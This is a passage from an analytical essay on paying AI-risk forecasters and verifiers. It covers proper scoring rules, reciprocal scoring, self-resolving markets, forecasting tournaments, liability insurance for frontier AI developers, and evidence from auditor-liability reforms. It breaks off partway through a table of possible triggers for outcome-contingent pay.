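Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to be willing and able to pay in 2030. Escrow would normally solve this, but money that Yudkowsky could not spend before the end of the world would be worthless to him if he were right. A larger bet might use his house as security, since he could live in it until 2030. But someone with a house to pledge could probably borrow from a bank, perhaps on better terms, and would have little need for the bet.

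The small stake makes trust less of a problem, but $100 gives neither man much financial reason to spend even a day improving his estimate. The bet works better as a public record of their disagreement.

Prepayment gives people who warn of catastrophe a way to profit from being right, but it does not discourage auditors from passing a dangerous model. An auditor who cleared a model that then killed everyone would never have to return the fee, so the threat of losing it could not make the auditor more careful.

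## Paying forecasters before the question resolves

An institute or government agency that wants forecasts of AI risk can pay forecasters directly instead of having them stake their own money in a prediction market. A formula sets each payment based on the forecaster's stated probability and the eventual outcome. But most of today's forecasters will be dead before anyone can score a forecast about 2100, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the outcome, such as other forecasters' judgements or the answers to related questions that resolve sooner.

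### Scoring rules and small probabilities

A **proper scoring rule** is a pay formula under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Two are widely used. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, sets a penalty of (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule sets a penalty of −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

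If the true probability is p, the expected quadratic penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when f equals p. The expected logarithmic penalty is also smallest there, and stating some other f adds

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Both rules reward honesty, but by very different amounts when the event is unlikely. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent and each unit of penalty costs the forecaster $100,000.

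| Rule and forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, says 1% | $98,010 | $10 | $990 |
| Quadratic, says 0.1% | $99,800 | $0.10 | $998 |
| Logarithmic, says 1% | $460,500 | $1,005 | $5,600 |
| Logarithmic, says 0.1% | $690,800 | $100 | $7,007 |

Understating the risk tenfold costs a forecaster about $8 under the quadratic rule, so one who could correct the mistake with a day's research has almost no financial reason to do so. Under the logarithmic rule, the same mistake costs about $1,400.

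Part of that difference comes from the larger sums at stake under the logarithmic rule, which few forecasters could pay. If the sponsor scaled the penalties down so that the forecaster who says 0.1 percent could lose at most $100,000, the expected cost of the mistake would fall to about $200, which is still 25 times as much as under the quadratic rule. The wait reduces the expected cost further, because even $1,400 due in 2100 is worth only about $77 today to someone who discounts future money at 4 percent a year.

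### Why prizes for first place reward extreme forecasts

Witkowski et al. (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that, outside laboratories, sponsors rarely pay forecasters according to their scores. A competition with prizes for the best scores is easier to budget for, but it changes what forecasters have an incentive to report.

Suppose a tournament pays only the winner and asks about ten independent events, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 5 percent every time expects an average quadratic penalty of 0.0475, and one who answers zero every time expects 0.05. But there is a 60 percent chance that none of the events happens, and the forecaster who answered zero then beats everyone who answered honestly. If at least one happens, that forecaster probably loses, but earns no less by finishing last than by finishing second.

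Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) mention this danger in a footnote about their own scoring in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It is especially serious for questions about rare disasters, where the extreme answer that usually wins is that nothing will happen. A sponsor with a single prize could avoid the problem by raffling it, so that each forecaster's chance of winning falls in direct proportion to their penalty.

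### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome:

1. The organiser recruits people with good records on earlier questions and divides them into groups that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The organiser pays a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

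The idea is that people who expect the other group to aim for the truth can do no better than aim for it themselves. But the prize depends only on agreement, so forecasters could also settle on a less careful answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this risk with three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero without any work, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or build a careful model that gives 500 million. If they win only by giving the same answer, all three answers are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone.

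The careful answer becomes the only equilibrium of this kind if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work and believes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer. The first condition is plausible for a well-chosen panel, but the second is doubtful for AI risk, where experienced people reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

Even hard-working forecasters may have reason to hide what they find. Suppose a published estimate puts some risk at 1 percent, and all forecasters give it the same weight as their own research. One forecaster's research points to 5 percent, so she believes the risk is 3 percent. She expects the others' research to point to 3 percent on average, and expects them to combine this with the published estimate and say 2 percent, so she does best by saying 2 percent too. If the others reason the same way, their forecasts move closer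 to 1 percent and hers should follow, until everyone repeats the published figure.

Forecasters who also care about being right would not go that far. If this forecaster and others like her cared equally about being right and winning the prize, she would say about 2.3 percent. If they cared nine times as much about the prize, she would say about 1.4 percent. A larger prize can therefore pay for more research and still make the forecasts less honest. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate.

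Their practical answer is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster who has found it can safely use it. This works for public information but not for an evaluator's confidential test results, which may be the best evidence available about a new AI model. Members of Murphy and colleagues' panel can skip questions they have inside information about.

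Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams and checking the reasoning behind forecasts.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One competed for prizes based on real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The third was not rewarded for accuracy. The table shows each group's median error relative to the average in the unrewarded group, in standard deviations.

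| Group | Error in central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as outcome-based scoring on the main measure, central estimates. It did slightly worse on the second measure, though still better than no reward.

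The superforecasters on this experiment's reference panel competed for prizes based on real outcomes, so they had no reason to copy anyone. The experiment therefore left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that on a question about 2100, the reference panel would have no outcome to aim for either. The comparison with outcome-based pay was also weak. Each group's five best forecasters won $100, which averages little more than a dollar per participant and has the flaw of any prize for top places.

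The second test was closer to real use. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated American Covid-19 deaths and how much each of 13 policies would reduce them. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Together, the forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the official count was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Scoring the forecasters on outcomes might not have prevented these errors, but they would have lost money for making them. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams that are wrong in the same way can both earn full bonuses.

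In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15 percent on average. That is modest, but the participants had reputations for accuracy and little money at stake.

### Peer prediction and markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring is one kind of **peer prediction**, which pays people by comparing their reports with those of others. Another is choice-matching, in which each person picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. A person's score depends partly on how accurately the people who picked the same answer predicted the others' answers. People do best by picking the answer they actually believe, provided that those who share a view also share expectations about how others will answer. Such schemes can elicit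 honest opinions, but they don't ensure that those opinions are correct.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that also combines forecasters' information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. The final few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns or loses money according to how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs. If that forecast was q, the new one is f and the last one is r, the payment is proportional to

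r ln(f/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q))

Suppose each unit is worth $10,000 and a forecaster raises the estimate from 2 to 5 percent. If the last forecast is 6 percent, she earns about $258. If it is 2 percent, she loses about $121.

Two forecasters scored against each other in this way would have reasons to lie. Confident forecasts that agree earn more than uncertain ones, so the first forecaster might exaggerate to make the second more certain. If the second could not see the first forecast, the first would have reason to move towards what everybody already believed, as in the example with the published estimate. The market removes both temptations by placing enough forecasters, each with new information, between the person it pays and the last forecast. One exaggeration then has too little influence on the last forecast to be worthwhile.

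Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium. If each forecaster has one yes-or-no clue that is right 70 percent of the time, their formula implies that six later forecasts are enough. There are also dishonest equilibria, for example one where everyone repeats the same number, but there they would earn nothing because nobody would improve on the previous forecast.

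The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and hold clues that are independent of one another given the truth. AI forecasters break the last condition whenever they rely on the same benchmark results or essays. If everyone who comes later trusts the same flawed report, a forecaster who has spotted the flaw can expect to lose money by correcting for it. The proof also takes the clues as given, but the main reason to pay forecasters is that gathering information takes effort. Srinivasan and colleagues leave that case open and call for experiments.

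The evidence so far comes from simpler markets. *Self-resolving information markets* reports that markets that settled on features of the market itself were, on average, practically as accurate as otherwise identical markets that settled on real outcomes. Traders apparently answered the question as asked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), however, argues that an ordinary market that settles on its own price is a bubble with no underlying value. It also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75 percent of the results. The organisers paid traders on final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected to be paid on the results, so their accuracy is not evidence for self-settling markets. Traders might also answer less honestly if larger sums gave them more reason to manipulate the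 price.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Another way to avoid waiting is to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, and to give more weight to the winners' views on distant questions. This works only if the same people are good at both. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that good early stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

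The Forecasting Research Institute collected data on this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts on these subjects and half superforecasters. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

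The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's research. Months of structured debate barely narrowed this eightfold gap.

Waiting until 2100 would probably not settle the argument either, because the superforecasters' probability that humanity survives is only about 1.03 times the experts'.

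### Did accurate forecasters see more risk or less?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. It also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risks.

This finding shows that giving more weight to the forecasters who were most accurate on short-run questions would not have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk much. It does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasts, because nobody knows yet which long-run forecasts are right.

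The questions about AI progress did separate the groups. Both underestimated it, superforecasters more so.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

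Faster progress in language models probably explains all four results. Treated as one event, they are only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent and multiplying the probabilities would raise that to about 65 times. The results also concern how fast AI improves, and someone could be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

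Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Such rules do well when most of the events are unlikely, so a contest on short-run questions may mainly reward people who expect little to change. That would be a poor way to choose people to forecast an unprecedented disaster. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a reason for sponsors to pay for a large panel rather than one top forecaster.

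The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on extinction from people who forecast well over three.

### Looking for the questions that divide people

The institute has also used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This would be useful to a sponsor if it produced a question that resolves soon and whose answer would change both sides' minds.

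Suppose a worried forecaster puts extinction risk at 3 percent, sees a 20 percent chance that a developer loses control of a model by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 8 percent if that happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 1.75 percent if it doesn't, because 20 percent of 8 plus 80 percent of 1.75 is 3. A sceptic who puts extinction risk at 0.38 percent might see a 5 percent chance of the same event and raise his estimate to 2 percent if it happened. A sponsor could pay both in 2030 for their forecasts of the event.

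Even so, the forecasters would still disagree by a factor of four if the event happened and by a factor of six if it didn't. Their pay would depend only on their forecasts about loss of control, not on their judgement of how loss of control is linked to extinction. Since nobody would score those conditional estimates, the forecasters could also choose them for effect.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

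Direct evidence about forecasts over decades is scarce. Many old predictions are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses better data, from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether national borders would change.

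On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average quadratic penalty of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 and 0.092). Everyone's accuracy declined over longer periods, but errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Accuracy therefore lasted longer on the topic where expertise already helped with shorter-range forecasts. This gives some support to using short-run questions as proxies for long-run ones on the same subject, but two topics are too few to establish a rule.

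The samples were also small, with 13 people in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. Participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points and rounded anything close to zero down to zero, so 65 percent of answers were zero. We therefore can't learn from their scores whether anyone can tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk.

The follow-up paper *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) found that a government acting whenever the specialists' five-year forecasts reached 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of the countries that went nuclear, with false alarms for only 4 percent of those that didn't. The threshold would have to be far lower for forecasts of human extinction from AI, because the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk at only 3 percent.

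### What forecasting panels pay now

Murphy and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute run the largest current panel on AI. Since June 2025 they have asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public five or six questions a month. Most of the pay is flat. The table gives the published rates and the median time people spent on each of the first three surveys.

| Group | People | Flat pay per survey | Median time | Approximate hourly rate |
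|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

There are also prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. Human judges and language models score the explanations using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that participants cannot tailor their writing to them.

The panel scores accuracy against real outcomes where it can. Where no reliable data exist, members will estimate the answer when the question falls due, and the organisers will score the earlier forecasts against those estimates. For example, members forecast what share of the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid. They are still predicting other people's opinions, but those people will have seen five more years of evidence. For questions that nobody can settle in time, Murphy and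 colleagues plan to use methods such as reciprocal scoring or choice-matching. They used neither in the first three surveys and were still running experiments to choose between them.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative gathers forecasts for American policymakers on many subjects. In its 2025 season, according to its *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, all its professional forecasters earn the same $200 a month for eight to ten hours of work, paid quarterly. The organisers choose them for their accuracy and participation over the previous year. Accuracy therefore affects selection but not the rate of pay, and a forecaster who loses the place gives up $2,400 a year. This gives forecasters a reason to do well on questions that resolve within the year, but a careless answer about 2050 would not affect next year's selection.

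## Verifiers who bear the losses: insurers, guarantors and liable auditors

An auditor with $400,000 in escrow has little at stake compared with the harm an unsafe AI model could do. An insurer that promises to pay for that harm could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has reason to study the risk before signing. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes basing AI oversight on this incentive by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and leaving insurers to judge how safe the developers are.

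### Weil's case for the insurer

Weil criticises the use of licensed private verifiers, whom developers would typically choose and pay. A developer could shop for the most lenient verifier, so competition among verifiers would lower standards. The government could revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but identifying them would require the same expertise it lacked when it turned to private verifiers.

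A developer would choose and pay its insurer too, but leniency would cost the insurer money. Claims would exceed premiums if it charged a dangerous developer too little, though it would lose the customer if it charged too much. It could also write safety rules into the policy, monitor the developer and refuse to renew until the developer fixed a fault. The government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil says officials would not need expert judgement about which models are safe, though setting the minimum would require some idea of how much harm a model could do.

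In the earlier example, an auditor needed about $67 million at risk to justify $200,000 of extra testing, which lowered the chance of a visible failure within five years by 0.003. An insurer with a $1 billion policy would save $3 million on average from the same testing, if each failure used up the whole policy. An insurer that counted only one year's share of that saving, $600,000, would still pay for the testing. An insurer can also use the same capital to back many policies, provided they are unlikely to produce claims at the same time, whereas an auditor would have to lock up money for each client.

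Weil expects policies to run for a year and cover the whole developer, with a new assessment after a major change such as a large training run or the release of a model's weights. This suits a technology that changes every few months. But an insurer that expects a loss can decline to renew and leave it to someone else, which an auditor whose pay is deferred for five years cannot do.

### Laboratories that insurers paid for

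Advocates of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products, but Weil argues that its example supports the case for insurance instead. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. They paid when buildings burned, so they wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want serious testing. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought or used it, and their wishes have little influence on what a developer pays for.

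Weil's other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars. He argues that the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money on claims if the ratings are wrong.

Both examples support a narrower conclusion than Weil's. The insurers bore the losses, while the laboratory and the institute only did the testing. On this account, the testers stayed honest because they worked for insurers who wanted the truth, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. Car insurers also handle claims every day and can soon see whether a rating predicts injuries, but an insurer of frontier AI would have few claims to check its testers against.

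Ronen (2006), in *A proposed corporate governance reform*, worked out a similar arrangement for company accounts after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom:

1. An insurer reviews a company's risk of misstating its accounts and offers to cover investors' losses up to a limit, for a stated premium.
2. Shareholders approve the cover, and the company publishes the limit and the premium.
3. The insurer appoints and pays the auditor, or lets the company choose from an approved list.
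4. If the auditor objects to the accounts, the insurer withdraws the cover or renegotiates it.
5. If a misstatement comes to light later, the insurer compensates investors, who do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

Even an auditor paid a flat fee could face a claim from the insurer for missing a misstatement, and could also lose the work of auditing the insurer's other clients. If the premium were published, investors could see how much the insurer trusted the accounts. An AI developer's customers could use its premium as a similar warning.

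Ronen expects companies to buy cover only up to the expected loss. A company with a 5 percent chance of a misstatement that costs shareholders $1 billion would buy $50 million of cover, so if the misstatement happened, the insurer would bear only a twentieth of the damage. In 2014 The Economist called Ronen's plan the most elegant solution to the auditors' conflict of interest but noted that no insurer had offered such cover voluntarily, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform*.

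### Losses too large for any insurer

Weil accepts that insurance premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for that much damage. Weil concludes that when the damage exceeds what an insurer can pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Suppose $200,000 of careful testing lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The testing is worth $10 million to society, but it saves an insurer with a $1 billion policy only $10,000 in expected claims, so the insurer will not pay for it.

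One of Weil's remedies is to make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. He compares this to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which an accident at one American nuclear reactor leads to charges on every licensed reactor. Suppose five developers can pay $20 billion each and one of them causes $60 billion of damage. If the developer at fault pays all it can and the other four split the rest, victims get the full amount and each rival pays $10 billion. Developers would then have a reason to insist on good audits of one another. If all five instead split the bill equally from the start, the developer at fault would pay only $12 billion and have less reason to be careful. Even together, the five could pay only $100 billion, which is less than 1 percent of what Covid-19 cost.

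Weil also suggests a public backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, where the government shares extreme losses and the law limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. This would help victims, but it wouldn't make insurers test more carefully, because taxpayers would bear the additional losses.

Punitive damages for near misses would do more for incentives, because courts could impose them before a catastrophe. Suppose a reckless practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor incident that reaches court. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion, so the damages after a minor incident would have to be $20 billion to match it. If the court put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the damages would fall to $2 billion. The remedy depends on a forecast that nobody can check, and it gives developers a strong reason to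 conceal near misses. Still, courts could impose these damages far more often than damages for an actual catastrophe. If policies covered them, insurers would also have to account for the remote risk when setting premiums.

Finally, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A court could punish an insurer that published a 0.1 percent risk while estimating 2 percent internally, but it would struggle to punish one that sincerely believed the lower figure, since even a disaster would not prove the estimate wrong. Rating agencies responded to a similar liability by refusing to let companies quote their ratings, but insurers could not avoid this duty without leaving the business.

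Finally, Weil argues that the same precautions prevent small and large losses. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment played a part. The argument is convincing for security and containment but weaker for dangers that give no warning. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might produce no claims before its first disaster, so an insurer would have no earlier losses from which to learn that it should test for that ability.

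### One insurer or many

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes almost the opposite view of where insurance helps most, arguing that there is most room for improvement where markets do not already punish carelessness. A developer loses sales when its product fails its customers, but it may have less reason to avoid harming strangers, particularly if it could never pay the full damages. Insurance also weakens the policyholder's own reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring more than makes up for this.

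Trout would therefore make insurance mandatory only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover itself. A single insurer would not have to compete on price. Trout cites critics who have documented insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and even helping customers hide information or avoid liability through box-checking. Weil, by contrast, relies on competition to make premiums accurate.

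Trout's concern about price competition is strongest for rare disasters, because an insurer that charges too little for them can profit for years, like the fund managers who sold options against unlikely events. But a mutual owned by a handful of developers might be reluctant to impose costly conditions on them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although other organisations funded the research.

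### The case for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball, two leading advocates of private verification, argue that competing verifiers would understand AI better than legislators do and keep standards up to date. Verifiers also have some advantages over insurers, because they can examine risks that no policy covers and a licensing law can require them to warn the government. An insurer that discovers a severe danger can protect itself by cancelling the policy. If the danger is moderate, the insurer can raise the premium, and the developer may choose to pay it rather than fix the fault. After an incident, the insurer also has a reason to argue that the policy does not apply.

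To protect verifiers from pressure, Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. Such a body would need the same scarce expertise, as Weil would point out, but checking whether an auditor did its work takes less expertise than deciding from scratch whether a model is safe.

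The two approaches can also be combined. Brundage and colleagues, who include Weil and Ball, want audits partly because insurers need reliable information. Weil says an insurer could hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. Weil would also add an insurance requirement to the licensing bill now before Congress. Insurers could then cover the losses they can afford, while verifiers report to the government on losses too large for insurers to cover.

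### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Some companies already combine assessment and insurance, though for much smaller risks. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and planned to offer insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025). It certifies AI agents against a standard with 50 requirements. It has also insured the voice-AI company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, or false statements by the AI (TBPN Digest, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026).

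AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million and are backed by established insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC may have little more at stake than an ordinary certifier. AIUC also earns money when a customer passes and buys a policy. A competitor, Klaimee, advertises risk evaluation, certification and liability insurance in under 24 hours. The most basic audit described by Brundage and colleagues takes at least a few weeks, so a company's willingness to insure an AI system does not prove that anyone has examined it closely.

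Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. Its aiSure product can back an AI provider's warranty that it will compensate customers if its system makes too many errors. The insurer Mosaic, in partnership with Munich Re, offers up to 15 million euros or dollars of such cover. It pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. It does not cover outages, data breaches or negligent deployment, which are left to other policies (Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*).

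This comes close to an ideal trigger for outcome-contingent pay. The result arrives quickly, and according to Reinsurance News, insurers can use measured performance data to settle a claim without a long investigation. But it works because the losses are ordinary. Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent events with small losses, unlike policies against catastrophe.

The market for larger risks is thin. AIUC has estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*), which is 2,000 times its maximum cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers advertise cover for some threats, such as hallucinations and deepfakes, and exclude others. The hardest new problem is that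 a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from many customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on premiums from some customers to offset losses from others. The study is based on insurers' public statements, which may suggest more generous cover than their contracts provide.

Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, read insurers' filings and found that most policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers who exclude AI as "regulating by withdrawal". Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, where it started tiny and reached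 $16.6 billion a year. However, cyber insurers had thousands of customers to learn from, and Weil's mandate would apply to a handful of developers.

There is also not yet much of a claims record to show whether these insurers judge AI well. The insurer Allianz reports that confirmed AI losses remain relatively low and that many are hidden in claims under cyber, product liability and other policies (Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). None of the specialist AI insurers appears to have published figures for claims paid.

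### When audit partners could lose their homes

Financial auditing provides much better evidence on whether risking personal wealth improves an assessor's work. In a traditional British partnership, each partner was liable for the others' mistakes. If a firm with £50 million of capital lost a £150 million lawsuit, the partners might have to pay the remaining £100 million from their own savings and houses. From 2001, firms could become limited liability partnerships, in which only the firm's capital and the negligent partner's personal wealth are at risk.

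Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, studied 392,987 audits by 95 British firms between 1999 and 2008. Of these firms, 38 switched from unlimited to limited liability. The study compared how often auditors qualified their opinions and how much clients seemed to manipulate their profits, before and after the switch and against firms that kept unlimited liability. It found no significant change in audit quality, fees or market shares.

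This does not show that liability is useless, because the switch may have had two effects that cancelled out. Partners had less reason to check their colleagues' work, but more reason to be careful in their own, because care now protected their personal assets. Larger firms and those with riskier clients were also more likely to switch, although comparing each firm with its own past removes lasting differences between firms. After switching, firms did take on more publicly traded clients, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, and these clients' share of their fees rose by about 2.7 percentage points. Auditors accepted more risk when they had less to lose, which suggests that AI auditors with more at stake would turn down the most dangerous developers.

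China instead increased auditors' personal liability. Most of its audit firms had been limited companies, which protected even negligent partners' personal wealth. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) found that clients of such firms were more likely to report fraudulently than clients of unlimited partnerships, though this may be because more careful auditors chose partnerships. From 2010 the government required audit firms to become limited liability partnerships, which put negligent partners' own wealth at risk. *Legal liability, government intervention, and auditor behavior* (He, Pan and Tian, 2017) found that auditors then qualified more opinions, allowed less manipulation of profits and charged higher fees. Records of working hours show that they also spent more time on each audit, particularly for clients in financial distress.

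The British and Chinese results are consistent if audit quality depends on whether the person who does the work can lose money. Quality held steady after the British reform, which left that person exposed to losses, and improved after the Chinese reform, which newly exposed that person to them. The Chinese gains were larger for local audit firms and for clients that local governments controlled, so gains may be smaller where courts and regulators already work well.

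Some of the extra warnings may have been false alarms. In *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners’ Audit Quality?*, Chang studied financially distressed companies in Taiwan from 1999 to 2023. Among clients that did not go bankrupt, audit partners were still more likely to warn of possible failure after investors had sued them. The effect weakened if a court ruled in the partner's favour. Like the rating agencies after Dodd-Frank, these partners had more to fear from missing a failure than from wrongly predicting one.

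Making clients liable can also improve audits. Some American states have dropped a rule that limited how far auditors could blame a careless client for a loss, which shifted legal risk from auditors to clients. Clients then paid more for audits and corrected their accounts less often, according to the Fox School of Business' *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*. This supports the theoretical case for making AI developers bear more of the harm they cause.

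Auditors can bear only so much liability. Lennox and Li cite an estimate that a court award of €200 million to €400 million could bring down one of the four largest audit firms in Britain, and that €30 million to €40 million could bring down a smaller one. The largest firms can no longer buy enough insurance, according to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales. In an example it gives, a court holds an employee 80 percent responsible for a fraud, a software company 10 percent and the auditor 10 percent. If the employee has no money and the software company has closed, the auditor may have to pay everything.

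An AI auditor could be in the same position after a cyberattack if nobody could find the criminals and the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. A law that limited the auditor's liability to its own share of the blame would make the risk easier to insure. The Chinese evidence suggests that the individuals who did the testing should keep some of that risk themselves. But evaluators at a non-profit are employees who don't share in profits as partners do, and they would probably want much higher salaries before they put their homes at risk.

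## Applying outcome-contingent pay to AI: triggers, judges and legal limits

Many evaluators could accept a contract that puts part of one fee at risk for about a year, though few would pledge their homes. Whether the contract made them more careful would depend mainly on the trigger, the event that causes them to lose the money. In the contract theory calculations, events that happen early and often worked better than rare disasters, and AI has several possible triggers of this kind.

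### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Time to resolution | How often it happens | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second assessor contradicts the first | Weeks to a year | As often as the payer buys a second test | The second assessor, then a panel |
| Outsiders find a flaw within a set period | Days to months | Often, if the public can attack the system | A panel that repeats the attack |
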